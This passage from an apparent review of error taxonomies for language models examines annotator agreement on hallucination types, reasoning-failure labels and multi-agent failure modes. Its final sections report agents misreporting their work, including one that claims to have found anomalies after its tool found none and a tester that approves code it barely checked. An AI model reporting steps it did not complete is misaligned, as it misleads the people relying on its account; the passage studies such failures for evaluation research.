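The entity example has the same problem as the sentence about Marie Curie. An editor could change "COVID-19" to "Ebola", or could keep the subject and write that the vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year. The mistake is an entity error if the editor makes the first correction and a relation error if the editor makes the second. Choosing between the two labels means guessing which true sentence the summary should have contained.

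### Agreement on FRANK's types

Pagnoni and colleagues collected 2,250 summaries from systems that are now very old. The summaries covered 250 articles from each of two news datasets, CNN/DM, whose summaries average three sentences, and XSum, whose summaries have one. Three crowd workers who had passed a qualification test judged each sentence. They first decided whether the sentence was factual, and if it wasn't, they chose the type of error, or several types if it had several errors.

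Pagnoni and colleagues had three workers judge each of 4,942 sentences. Fleiss's kappa was 0.58 for whether a sentence was factual and 0.39 for the type of error, with "other" as an eighth label. The figure for type covers only sentences that all three workers judged not factual, and agreement might well have been lower on more debatable errors. The paper also reports that 73.9% of workers agreed with the majority's choice of type, but a two-to-one split on every sentence would give 67%.

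They also compared the workers' majority verdict with an expert's on 201 items and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. The paper's introduction ties this figure to the yes-or-no decision, so it isn't evidence about error types. It can exceed the 0.58 between individual workers because a majority vote cancels out individual mistakes. Suppose half of the sentences contain an error and each worker independently judges 88% of all sentences correctly. Any two workers then agree on 79% of the sentences, which gives a kappa of 0.58. Their majority is right 96% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.92 with an expert who is never wrong.

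When two workers chose "coreference" and the third disagreed, the third saw no error in 69.7% of cases. Pagnoni and colleagues think the third worker missed the error, because someone who has just read the article easily supplies a missing name without noticing. When two workers chose "relation" or "circumstance" and the third disagreed, the third often chose "out of article". If the article says that the FDA approved a vaccine and the summary says that the FDA funded it, one reader may see a wrong verb and another may see new information. The distinction between contradicting a source and adding to it is therefore hard to apply at this level too.

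Only about 1% of errors fell under "other", which Pagnoni and colleagues take to mean that the typology is complete. This is weak evidence that the types are real distinctions, because a scheme built from the parts of a sentence can classify almost any error.

### What the types predicted

Automatic metrics provided a first test of whether the types matter in practice. Pagnoni and colleagues correlated each metric's scores with human judgements, controlling for the dataset and the summariser. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in the summary and the article, had the highest correlation, at only 0.27. They then left out each of three groups of errors in turn: those within one statement (relation, entity and circumstance), those between statements (coreference and discourse link) and unverifiable content (out of article and grammatical). BERTScore's correlation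 came mainly from unverifiable content. FactCC, a classifier trained partly on artificial mistakes, was best at errors within a statement and almost useless for errors between statements. DAE, which checks each grammatical link between words separately, was the best metric for errors between statements.

The pattern was not stable. In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022) tested three metrics on the same annotations. One was a later version of DAE, trained on human labels, which did best on unverifiable content and poorly on the other two groups. Either the new version or a change in method could explain this reversal, because Guo and colleagues flipped each group's labels instead of leaving the group out. All three metrics generally did worst on errors between statements. Two got positive results for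 these errors on XSum, but XSum summaries are single sentences, and FRANK records only a handful of such errors there.

Even a stable pattern would reflect the metrics more than the summarisers. A metric that checks whether each word of the summary appears in the article will detect new material, but it will miss two swapped names if both appear in the article, whatever caused the swap.

Differences between the summarisers are somewhat better evidence. FRANK's figures imply that the weakest system on CNN/DM made entity errors in about 34% of its summaries and coreference errors in about 11%. For BART, a later model with large-scale pretraining, entity errors fell to about 6%, but coreference errors only to about 8%.

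Copying is a plausible reason, since a system that copies whole sentences from an article will get few names wrong but can easily copy a "they" without the sentence that makes clear who "they" are. Coreference errors may therefore have their own cause. The evidence is thin because it rests on roughly 28 summaries with coreference errors for the weakest system and 20 for BART, and workers overlooked this type more than any other.

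### Natural and inserted errors

Newer datasets differ in where their errors come from. Belikova and Rykov call errors natural if a model made them while doing its ordinary task, as in FRANK, and synthetic if someone inserted them. Some errors fall between the two because a model made them but researchers provoked them, for example by withholding the text the model needed to answer a question.

*HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 types of error in answers to questions about images, such as a wrong colour, a misread sign or a slip in arithmetic. The researchers used another model, Gemini-3-Pro, to insert errors into correct answers and to label the errors in incorrect ones. Inserted errors account for 46.5% of the training items. Three people then checked the labels of 100 test items. Two accepted 80 each and the third accepted 76. The three pairs of annotators agreed on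 76%, 74% and 66% of the items.

Chance would produce agreement of 66% to 68% at those acceptance rates, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.25, 0.24 and 0.01. The published percentages imply that all three accepted the same 54 items and rejected the same 4, so they agreed little about which labels were wrong. Jin and colleagues say the disputes were mostly about type, such as whether a wrong number was a misperceived quantity or a miscalculation. The test was strict in one respect, because items averaged 4.6 marked errors and a single doubtful label could be enough to reject an item.

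Jin and colleagues also tested whether type labels help a model correct itself. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B four rounds of feedback on its answers to 733 questions. Its accuracy rose from 68.8% to 77.6% when the feedback marked the faulty words, and to 79.4% (13 more questions) when it also named the type of error and gave instructions for that type. On a second benchmark, adding types slightly raised this model's rate of hallucinated responses, from 53.1% to 54.2%, and slightly lowered an older model's, from 30.4% to 28.3%. If different types of error needed different repairs, naming them should have helped more than this.

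Agreement is much higher in datasets made entirely of inserted errors. For *HalluVerse25*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) took factual sentences from Wikipedia biographies, picked one of three types at random and had GPT-4 insert an error of that type. An entity error replaces a name or date, a relation error changes how things are connected, and a sentence error makes the whole statement false. Two native speakers of each language saw the original and altered sentences together and chose an error type, or 0 if there was no error or the grammar was wrong. Kappa was 0.75 for English, 0.72 for Arabic and 0.81 for Turkish.

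*Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied much the same procedure to dialogue summaries and answers to questions. Kappa was 0.83 for English, 0.79 for Arabic, 0.76 for Turkish and 0.74 for Hindi.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that making errors to fit the definitions can't fully explain the high agreement. In the study, GPT-4o inserted errors of 11 types and then checked its own work against written criteria. Two team members assessed each of 1,240 results. Only 66.4% met the definitions and criteria, and the two assessors agreed 80.6% of the time. If an item passed only when both accepted it, and if they rejected items about equally often, kappa was roughly 0.47.

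| Dataset | Errors | What annotators did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | Natural | Chose among 8 labels | Kappa 0.39 |
| HalluScope | Natural and inserted | Accepted or rejected existing labels (12 types) | 66–76%, kappa about 0.01–0.25 |
| HalluVerse25 | Inserted | Chose among 4 labels, with the original beside the altered text | Kappa 0.72–0.81 |
| Halluverse-M3 | Inserted | Chose among 4 labels, with the original beside the altered text | Kappa 0.74–0.83 |
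| HAD | Inserted | Accepted or rejected the intended label (11 types) | 80.6%, kappa about 0.47 |

Showing annotators both versions of a sentence probably matters as much as inserting the error, because they can find the error by seeing which words changed. A reader of a real summary has to find the error first and then imagine the correct sentence. *HalluVerse25* and *Halluverse-M3* also have fewer error types, and their annotators had formal training sessions.

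Seeing a candidate error seems to help with natural errors too. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) had people review errors that a language model had suggested in an existing collection of summaries. They agreed on whether the suggestions were errors with a kappa of 0.73 on 150 examples, but this doesn't measure agreement on the type of error. They also found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent, so people who work without suggestions evidently miss many errors.

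It is therefore reasonable to infer that annotators agree more when errors are deliberately inserted, but nobody has isolated this effect. Doing so would require the same annotators to label natural and inserted errors with the same guidelines and display.

### Labels that depend on the scheme

High agreement within a dataset doesn't make its types the right ones. Take the summary that dates the FDA's approval to 2014 instead of 2019. In FRANK this is a circumstance error. The guidelines for *HalluVerse25* count dates as entities, so there it is an entity error. *Halluverse-M3* represents a statement as

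p = ⟨r; e₁, …, eₖ; a⟩,

where r is the relation, the e's are the entities and a stands for attributes such as dates and quantities. A changed entity makes an entity error, but a changed relation or attribute makes a relation error. By this definition, the wrong year is a relation error. All three researchers behind *HalluVerse25* also worked on *Halluverse-M3*, so the difference can't be put down to rival schools of thought.

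Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues say that every case has exactly one type under their constraints. The claim depends on those constraints. "The FDA rejected the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019" has both a wrong entity and a wrong relation, so it fits neither the definition of an entity error nor that of a relation error. If it still counts as a version of the original statement, it isn't a sentence error either. The dataset avoids such cases by allowing only one small edit per item, but a model can easily produce them.

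The sentence type is the least clear of the three. The *HalluVerse25* guidelines give an example of a sentence error in which a Science Award in 2018 becomes an Academy Award for acting in 2019, though a reader could just as well see a wrong award and a wrong year. GPT-4o, now an old model, identified 99% of English entity errors and 95% of relation errors but only 52% of sentence errors, and it labelled most of the rest as entity errors. Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin suggest that sentence errors are more complex and more subjective. The model's labels may also be reasonable, since the boundary between the types is unclear.

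In these datasets, an error is a departure from the original sentence, whether or not that sentence is true. One example in the instructions for GPT-4 changes "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in Chemistry" to say that she won two in physics. Both versions are false, since Curie won one prize in each field.

*HAD* has a more serious mismatch between its labels and its data. It defines a factual recall error as a wrong simple fact that results from the model being unable to recall or access knowledge. But GPT-4o produced these errors by altering correct answers when asked to, so they didn't result from a failure of recall.

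Xu and colleagues then trained a detector on such data and gave it passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The passages helped with some types far more than others, as these F1 scores show:

| Type in HAD | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall error | 35.9 | 37.8 |
| Factual inference error (facts confused or misinterpreted) | 26.9 | 52.2 |
| Fabricated entity | 81.5 | 98.0 |
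| Fictional attribution (unverifiable claim about a real entity) | 70.5 | 87.9 |

A reference work helped least with recall errors, though it should have helped most with them if the names were apt. The test set has only 66 recall errors and 54 inference errors, so the exact differences may change with more data. The results show what a detector needs in order to notice an error, and a detector can lack a fact that the original model had learned.

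The detector did not transfer well to at least one set of natural errors. On *HAD*'s own test set, where half the items contained an error, it judged 89% of the items correctly. On FaithBench, a collection of summaries by real models, its balanced accuracy was 52%, where guessing gives 50%. The best system tested on FaithBench reached only 58%, so the change from inserted to natural errors may not be the only reason for the drop. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data can't fully capture the diversity of natural errors.

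### Where an error begins and ends

Annotators can't agree on an error's type unless they first identify the same error. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups marked errors in summaries, one making 176 marks and the other 154. Their agreement, measured as F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.340 when overlapping marks counted as a match and 0.199 when the type also had to match. Most marks didn't match any from the other group, and about two in five of the matches had different types.

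Which words an annotator marks can also decide the error type. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1911. In the sentence "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903", an annotator who marks "1903" will probably label it a temporal error, and one who marks "Chemistry" will probably label it an entity error.

Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual dataset of hallucinated answers, keeps every annotator's marks, so this variation can be measured. Its makers wrote questions based on Wikipedia pages, had models answer without seeing the pages, and selected fluent answers that seemed to contain errors. The 154 texts that Belikova and Rykov reanalysed are English answers from this dataset, each with about 11 sets of marks. They scored each annotator against both the majority reference, which is the characters that more than half of the others marked, and the union,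 which is every character that anyone else marked.

Suppose three people mark the Curie sentence and choose "1903", "in 1903" and "Chemistry in 1903". For the first person, the majority reference is "in 1903" and the union is "Chemistry in 1903". The mark "1903" matches neither exactly. Scored by shared characters, it gets an F1 of 0.73 against the majority and 0.38 against the union, even though all three people probably noticed the same false claim.

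The averages for the real data vary just as much:

| Measure | Against the majority | Against the union |
|---|---|---|
| Exact boundaries (F1) | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Shared characters (F1) | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Containment (F1) | 0.410 | 0.750 |

Belikova and Rykov propose the containment measure for cases in which one person marks a smaller part of what another marked. It combines the share of a person's marks that lie wholly inside a reference mark with the share of reference marks that contain one of that person's marks. A broader reference makes containment easier and exact matches rarer, so the two scores move in opposite directions. Containment is lenient, since marking one character inside each reference mark earns a perfect score while covering 3.1% of the marked text.

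Annotators often differ in how much text they mark, but this doesn't explain most of their disagreement. In 22.3% of the 6,280 pairs of marks that differed, one annotator's marks fell inside the other's and had the same number of separate pieces. In the rest, the annotators marked partly or entirely different text, or divided it differently.

A clearer task may reduce the problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, gave 150 Chinese answers from Mu-SHROOM to 40 people and asked them to correct the text with as few changes as necessary. Four people rewrote each answer, two with Google and two with GPT-4o for checking facts. The researchers treated every deleted token as part of a hallucination. If k of n annotators delete a token, agreement on it is

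a = 1 − k(n − k) / (n(n − 1)/2),

which is the share of pairs who treated the token alike. Average agreement was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for the original marks. All four rewriters deleted the same 157 tokens per answer on average, whereas the original annotators unanimously marked only 30.

The gap is probably too large to be an accident, but the comparison is imperfect. The original annotators were different people who could consult only Wikipedia, and there were up to six per answer, which makes unanimity harder than it is with four. The formula also makes no correction for chance, so people who delete most of an answer will agree often whatever their reasons. The figure of 0.462 is oddly low, because even people who marked tokens at random, all at the same rate, would agree at least half of the time on average. Perhaps the calculation left out tokens that nobody had marked, which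 would understate the original annotators' agreement.

Rewriting also changes what counts as the error. One answer in the experiment named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. The rewriter replaced the film with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, so the deleted sentence was true of that film but no longer belonged in an answer about *Lights Out*. The rule "delete whatever a correct answer can't keep" is easier to follow than "mark the hallucination", but it doesn't show where the original mistake was. Liu, Chen and colleagues did not sort the errors into types, so it is unknown whether rewriters would agree on the types.

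The types in this section are best regarded as conventions for deciding which words to mark as wrong. People can learn a small set of them and apply it consistently when the error is obvious, which makes the labels useful to an editor. But the labels do little to explain why a model made the mistake. Coreference errors are the most likely exception, because copying sentences out of context would explain both how they arise and why they persisted in models that got most names right.

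## A reasoning failure whose frequency depended on the order of the tests

To classify a reasoning error, an annotator has to read the model's working as well as its answer. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Madhu Sudhan Rao Beesetty set out to measure an error called Compositional Collapse, in which a model identifies a required part of a problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, and later drops or misapplies it. After checking the measurement, Beesetty withdrew an initial finding that this was the most common failure in every model.

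### How the judge sorted the failures

Twelve models each answered 22 school-level word problems in nine languages, and the study used eleven languages overall. The problems came from only eight templates with different numbers filled in. Beesetty removed 60 technical failures, leaving 2,316 answers, of which 1,546 were wrong.

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the question, the reference answer and the tested model's full output. It decided whether the final answer was correct and then looked for three kinds of failure, quoting the evidence for each or writing "none". The three were Compositional Collapse; Reasoning Drift, in which the early steps are correct but a later one introduces an error that carries through the rest; and Format Instability, which applied to only one group of problems. Wrong answers with no evidence for any of the three went into a residual category, Mismodeling.

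The definitions of Collapse and Drift make overlap likely. Suppose a model is asked how far a van travels if it drives at 60 km/h for two hours and then at 40 km/h for one hour. The model writes that the speed falls to 40 for the last hour, but then multiplies 60 by 3 and answers 180 km instead of 160. This is Collapse because the model drops the lower speed after identifying it. The same error is also Drift because a correct early step is followed by a wrong one.

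To give each answer a single label, a program tested the categories in a fixed order, with Collapse first, and stopped at the first match. Ten invented failures show how much this can matter:

| Number of failures | Evidence for | Label if Collapse comes first | Label if Drift comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Collapse only | Collapse | Collapse |
| 2 | Drift only | Drift | Drift |
| 5 | Both | Collapse | Drift |
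| Total: 10 | | 8 Collapse, 2 Drift | 3 Collapse, 7 Drift |

The results for real failures were similar to those for the invented ones. Of the 1,546 wrong answers, 775 (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, and 761 of those had evidence for only Collapse and Drift. When Beesetty tested Drift first, the most common label changed from Collapse to Drift for eleven of the twelve models. Mismodeling is the label for failures that fit no other category, so only the order of the other tests matters, and there are six possible orders. Across the six, Collapse accounted for 26.4% to 76.4% of failures and Drift for 14.9% to 64.7%. Each was the most common label in three of the orders.

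Only 10.9% of the failures by Claude Sonnet 5, which was also the judge, had evidence for more than one category, against 30.5% to 72.3% for the other models. Its errors may be easier to classify, or it may have judged its own working more favourably. Weak models increased the overlap but don't account for all of it. Without the four models that got fewer than 10% of the answers right, 38.7% of failures still fitted more than one category.

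Some comparisons don't depend on the order. The category tested first receives every failure with evidence for it, so the judge must have found evidence of Collapse in 76.4% of failures and of Drift in 64.7%. Collapse is still more common, but each category covers most of the failures, so calling either one dominant means little. Counting every label, as *UniACE* does, avoids a tie-break, but the percentages are then shares of labels, not of failed runs. The ten invented failures would have 15 labels, 53% of them Collapse.

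The order of tests can matter just as much without a judge model. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) used fixed rules to label the failures of three small Polish-language models that had to call software tools. The rules checked first for a wrong final answer, then malformed output, then missing or misordered tool calls. For one model, reversing the order would have changed 101 of 140 labels, or 72%.

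In another of Prejzner's models, one defect could produce two labels. The model sometimes wrote a tool's name in the wrong field, so the software rejected the instruction as malformed. Because the tool never ran, a required call was also missing. On six tasks where this happened, a program that rewrote the malformed instruction turned five failures into successes. The six tasks used only three different prompts, but the result is good evidence that both labels had the same cause.

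### Whether people found the same failures

The order-neutral counts are reliable only if the judge's evidence is accurate. To check that evidence, Beesetty had native speakers of all eleven languages, one per language, review 179 answers. They decided whether each answer was correct and, if it wasn't, whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They did not see the category's name or the judge's verdict.

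Reviewers and judge agreed almost perfectly on correctness, with a kappa of 0.932. On Collapse, kappa was 0.093 for the 142 answers that the reviewers considered wrong:

| | Reviewer: Collapse | Reviewer: not Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: Collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Judge: not Collapse | 14 | 34 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142 answers, or 50.7%, when chance alone would produce 45.7%.

Low agreement could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply, or that this judge applied it unusually. A second native speaker of each language therefore reviewed the same 142 answers, and these reviewers marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the two groups of people agreed at a kappa of 0.659, while neither group agreed with the judge at more than 0.094. Even if every unclear answer counts as Collapse, the kappa between the two groups is 0.467.

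Beesetty then gave the same judge model the instructions that the people had received, word for word. The model now had an "unclear" option and used it for 15 of the 121 answers. On the other 106, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 under the original prompt to 0.636.

| Comparison on Collapse | Answers | Kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second reviewers | 121 | 0.659 | 83.5% |
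| Original prompt and first reviewers | 121 | 0.074 | 50.4% |
| Original prompt and second reviewers | 121 | 0.094 | 52.1% |
| Human instructions and first reviewers | 106 | 0.537 | 77.4% |
| Human instructions and second reviewers | 106 | 0.636 | 82.1% |
| Original prompt and human instructions | 106 | 0.197 | 58.5% |

The last row compares the model's labels before and after a change of instructions. The change made the new labels differ from the earlier ones almost as much as people's did.

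The two sets of instructions differed in at least four ways. The original prompt counted parts of a problem that the model had "noticed or invented", whereas the version given to people counted only what it had noticed. The original also asked for evidence of every failure in every answer, which may encourage a judge to find some. People answered a single yes-or-no question and had seen an example in which a model works out a quantity and then leaves it out of the last step. The original prompt also told the judge to compare answers with the reference. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

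The improvement is probably a little smaller than it looks. Leaving out the 15 answers that the judge found unclear removes some of the hardest cases, and this alone raised the original prompt's agreement with the second reviewers from 0.094 to 0.147. The human figure of 0.659 includes those cases. But leaving them out can't explain the rise from 0.147 to 0.636, because both figures are for the same answers.

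Using a second judge model would not have revealed the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the original prompt, agreed with the original judge at 0.333 but with the reviewers at no more than 0.090. Someone who compared only the two models might have concluded that the category was difficult but usable, and that the judge's rate was roughly right.

A similar gap between people and judge models appears in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu, 2026), which sorted model outputs into six categories. Two people labelled 300 outputs and agreed at a kappa of 0.906, with no disagreements about the four categories for wrong answers. Two passes by judge models agreed on 71.3% of another 600 outputs, but on none of the 36 in a category called Confidence Snowballing, in which an early error spreads through otherwise correct reasoning.

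In one of the paper's main findings, Oladri and colleagues report that when they stored a small model's weights at lower precision, Confidence Snowballing fell from 15.8% of its wrong answers to almost none, while a category for skipped steps rose from 44% to 78%. The model may have begun to fail differently, but the judge assigned those labels, and two people's perfect agreement on a different sample doesn't show that the judge assigned them correctly.

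### A missing clause that looked like a model failure

The judge found Collapse in 66.2% of the 142 wrong answers and the first reviewers in 36.6%, a ratio of 1.81. When Beesetty separated the results by language and problem, much of the difference came from one group of two problems. The ratio was 4.18 inside that group and 1.17 outside it, so the overall ratio makes the judge look more prone to finding Collapse than it was outside the group.

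Both problems ask what percentage of a group of puppies have spots. In the English version, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", 702 in total. With 99 other spotted puppies, the reference answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots", so a model that read them correctly would count 99 out of 900 and answer 11%. All twelve models scored zero on these problems in both languages, including models that got most other answers right.

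The judge compared a sensible answer to the translated question with the reference answer for the English one. The model had mentioned Ibrahim's puppies and then left them out of the spotted total, which the judge labelled Collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese cases. The two groups of reviewers used that label in 4 and 8 of the cases. One reviewer, who didn't know about the defect, noted that the model had treated the 702 puppies as unspotted because the question didn't mention spots.

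An automatic check that compared the numbers in each translation missed this error because the 13 was still there, but it found others. One was in a problem about five apartment complexes with eight vacant apartments in each. In the Chinese translation, every apartment was vacant, which changed the number of vacant apartments from 40 to 500.

The faulty translations explain much of why the judge found Collapse more often than people did, but they don't explain the low agreement. With that whole group of problems excluded, kappa between the judge and the first reviewers was still only 0.180. Two raters can find a failure about equally often and still disagree about which answers contain it.

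### The instrument and the category

These results cast much more doubt on the original judge and its prompt than on the category. Neither group of reviewers could reproduce the prompt's labels, and the tie-break determined which category came first. But people could apply a short definition of Collapse with reasonable consistency. Both groups saw the same example, however, which may have led them to the same narrow reading. A different example might give different results.

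The study also does not show how much Collapse and Drift would overlap under better instructions. The 50.1% figure comes from the original prompt, and Beesetty never asked the reviewers about Drift. With the human instructions, the judge found Collapse in only 44.3% of the 106 answers, so the overlap may well be smaller. Some overlap would probably remain, because an error like the one about the van would still fit both definitions.

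The study used only eight templates, all for school mathematics, so the amount of overlap might be quite different in other subjects. Each language had one reviewer per round, so a strict reviewer can't be distinguished from a difficult language. In Swahili, for instance, the judge found Collapse in 81.8% of wrong answers and the first reviewer found it in 18.2%, and either the reviewer's strictness or the language's difficulty could explain the gap. Beesetty personally reviewed the Telugu answers in the first round.

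The sample of 179 also isn't representative, because Beesetty balanced most of it by the judge's labels. The rates of 66.2% and 36.6% therefore can't be generalized to the whole benchmark. But the balancing doesn't easily explain why people agreed with each other and not with the judge, since both comparisons use the same answers.

Even a perfectly reliable label would describe only what the model wrote. Some models may lose track of a condition while others write it down but never use it, and a reader would label both as Collapse.

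### From categories to interventions

*The Architecture of Errors* distinguishes failure events, failure modes, published categories and interventions. In this case, the events are the 1,546 wrong answers, the modes are whatever went wrong inside the models, and the categories include Collapse and Drift. One possible intervention is to make a model list every condition in a problem and check each one before answering. Reordering the tests or rewriting the judge's prompt changed how the wrong answers were categorized, but not the answers themselves.

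The paper's strongest evidence that errors fall into a small number of recurring types is ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 categories that *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* introduced. A judge model examined 7,049 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets. It described the first major error in each answer, grouped the descriptions into categories and assigned each description to one category. When an answer contained several major errors, choosing the first was itself a tie-break based on position. The largest categories were Missing Required Element (15.6%), Specification Misinterpretation (11.5%) and Logical Reasoning Error (9.1%).

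In one ErrorAtlas example, a model had to solve a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001 in positive integers. It found all three ordered solutions, (10, 10, 1), (10, 1, 10) and (1, 10, 10), but gave only one as its final answer. ErrorAtlas classifies this as a missing element. It could also be classified as Compositional Collapse in Beesetty's taxonomy, because the model found required parts of the answer and then dropped them.

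The ErrorAtlas categories are only moderately stable. A second attempt with a rephrased prompt and more data recovered 88% of them, but one with a smaller model and half the data recovered 52%. When the researchers varied the prompt that describes individual errors and compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand, 25% of the pairs described different errors. Another judge model preferred the assigned category to a random alternative about 92% of the time, but a random alternative will often be obviously wrong. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* acknowledges that the categories are "inherently soft", since one mistake may reflect several underlying problems.

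*The Architecture of Errors* uses the number of categories to estimate how quickly new failure modes appear. It assumes that after T failures in a given area of use, the number of modes discovered is at most

A + σ ln T,

where A and σ are constants, up to a ceiling for that area. With A = 0, 17 categories and 10,000 failures, σ is about 1.85. Discovering five more modes would then take roughly 15 times as many failures. The original figure of 7,049 failures would change σ only slightly, to 1.92. A more serious problem is that the instructions for building ErrorAtlas allowed no more than 25 categories, so the list would have stayed short however varied the errors were.

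Interventions are a better test of whether the categories correspond to anything in the models. *The Architecture of Errors* cites an experiment in which models wrote programs for a computer to run instead of doing the arithmetic themselves. Calculation errors fell from 30% of failures to none, and the remaining failures were nearly all errors of reasoning or understanding. The result is partly guaranteed, since a computer doesn't make slips in arithmetic, but it shows that calculation errors can be removed separately, as one would expect of a real type.

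The paper says that existing interventions address 13 of the 17 ErrorAtlas categories. This count is hard to check because two of the four problems it lists as unsolved aren't ErrorAtlas categories (difficulty in breaking a problem down, and a user who wanted something different). The paper's discussion of missing elements is more useful. Software that restricts a model's output can force the model to fill in a required field, but can't make it mention a relevant detail that no field asks for. If this is right, the largest category in ErrorAtlas contains two types of error with different remedies, though the paper acknowledges it has no clean test of this.

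Nobody has reported a comparable test for Compositional Collapse. People can learn to apply the description fairly consistently, but so far there is no evidence that the errors it covers share a cause or a remedy.

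## Failure modes of AI agents

Reasoning errors of the kind Beesetty studied occur within a single answer. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles exchange messages. The log of a run, called a trace, can be thousands of lines long, and annotators have to decide which events in it led to a failure before they can name the failure.

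### How MAST was built

Much of the work on agent failures starts from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed it from 150 traces by open coding. Annotators read the traces without a fixed list of categories, described whatever had gone wrong, and then compared and merged their descriptions. They ended up with 14 failure modes in three groups:

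| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; mismatch between reasoning and action |
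| Task verification | Stopping too early; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

Suppose a user asks for a calculator program that can handle division by zero. A programmer agent promises to include this but leaves it out, and a tester agent approves the program after trying only addition. The weak test is a separate failure, incomplete verification. The missing code fits two modes in different groups, because it disobeys the task specification and is also a mismatch between reasoning and action. Annotators can record both modes, so they don't need a tie-break rule.

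*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an early count that put 42% of failures in the first group, "system design issues", 37% in the second and 21% in the third. An agent may repeat a step because its instructions are poor or because the model is weak, and the trace can look the same either way. Developers therefore may not be able to prevent all the failures in the first group by changing the design, though its name suggests they could.

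To test the definitions, annotators labelled 15 traces over three rounds and discussed their disagreements between rounds. Kappa reached 0.88 in the final rounds, which shows that a small group of experts can learn to read the definitions in the same way. How well people would agree with only the written definitions is still unknown, because the discussions had probably settled many borderline cases. An overall kappa is also weak evidence of agreement on individual modes. If a mode occurs in 3% of runs, there is a 63% chance that 15 runs contain no example of it.

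Cemri and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.79 on systems they had not used to build the taxonomy, and 0.77 between people and a judge model. The 0.79 figure is a better guide to how well the definitions apply to new traces, though annotators who refined the definitions together may still have shared unwritten habits.

### Annotators who worked separately

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured agreement before anyone had discussed the cases. They ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks, such as finding supermarkets near Chicago's Lincoln Park that sell ready-to-eat salad for under $15, and kept the 536 runs that failed. Three annotators practised on examples and then worked independently. For each run they chose all the categories that applied, one primary category, and the earliest step at which someone could have acted on the error. The four categories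 came from MAST:

| What annotators chose | Related MAST modes | Fleiss's kappa | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated task constraint | Disobeying the task specification | 0.696 | 90.9% |
| Repeated or stalled progress | Repeating steps; not recognising when to stop | 0.374 | 68.8% |
| Unresolved runtime condition | Failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task | 0.718 | 79.3% |
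| Inconsistent plan, action and outcome | Mismatch between reasoning and action | 0.688 | 82.6% |
| Exact set of categories | | 0.574 | 52.2% |
| Type of failing step | | 0.811 | 91.0% |

All three annotators picked the same failing step in 73.9% of runs, where a step could be an agent's decision, a tool call, a tool's result or the final answer. People seem to agree more about where a run went wrong than about what to call the fault. However, comparing exact sets of categories is a demanding test, since a disagreement about any one of the four categories makes two sets differ.

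Repeated or stalled progress is hard to label because annotators must decide when a retry becomes a repetition. The rule counts repetition only once the trace shows that the current plan can't succeed, so annotators have to judge when that became clear. The three annotators' kappa and raw agreement imply that they used the label in about 21% of their judgements. A fourth annotator, who reviewed the traces and all three sets of labels before making the final decisions, applied it to 54% of runs, including 86 where none of the three had chosen it.

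The primary categories are also less settled than they look. Pairs of annotators agreed on the primary category 89.9% of the time, but kappa was only 0.622. Both figures can hold only if one category made up at least 84% of the annotators' choices. No category exceeds 38% in the final labels, so the fourth annotator must have overruled at least 46% of the original choices. Yet other counts in the paper imply that 58% of the original annotations matched the final ones in every respect, including the primary category. These figures can't all be right, so the final shares may not show which failure is most common.

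On average, a failed run received 2.77 of the four categories. Luan and colleagues describe the categories as symptoms that can occur together rather than separate causes. This seems right, given how often the labels overlap.

### A judge model and human reviewers

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) audits 225 runs by agents that diagnose simulated industrial equipment. It uses "hallucination" broadly, for any thought or action that is inconsistent with the evidence, the task or the agent's role. In one run, a user asked whether the water flow of a machine called Chiller 6 had any anomalies. The detection tool returned nothing, but the last agent reported finding anomalies. This one false statement counts as a procedural hallucination because the agent claimed to have completed a step that had failed, and as a factual one because the tool had detected no anomaly.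 Of the runs with a hallucination, 48.7% had more than one type.

A judge model and one human reviewer labelled each run:

| Type | Definition | Runs where both found it | Runs where only one did | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An agent acts outside its role | 33 | 25 | 0.656 |
| Procedural | An agent skips, reorders or invents a required step | 78 | 43 | 0.613 |
| Factual | A claim contradicts the data | 50 | 39 | 0.595 |
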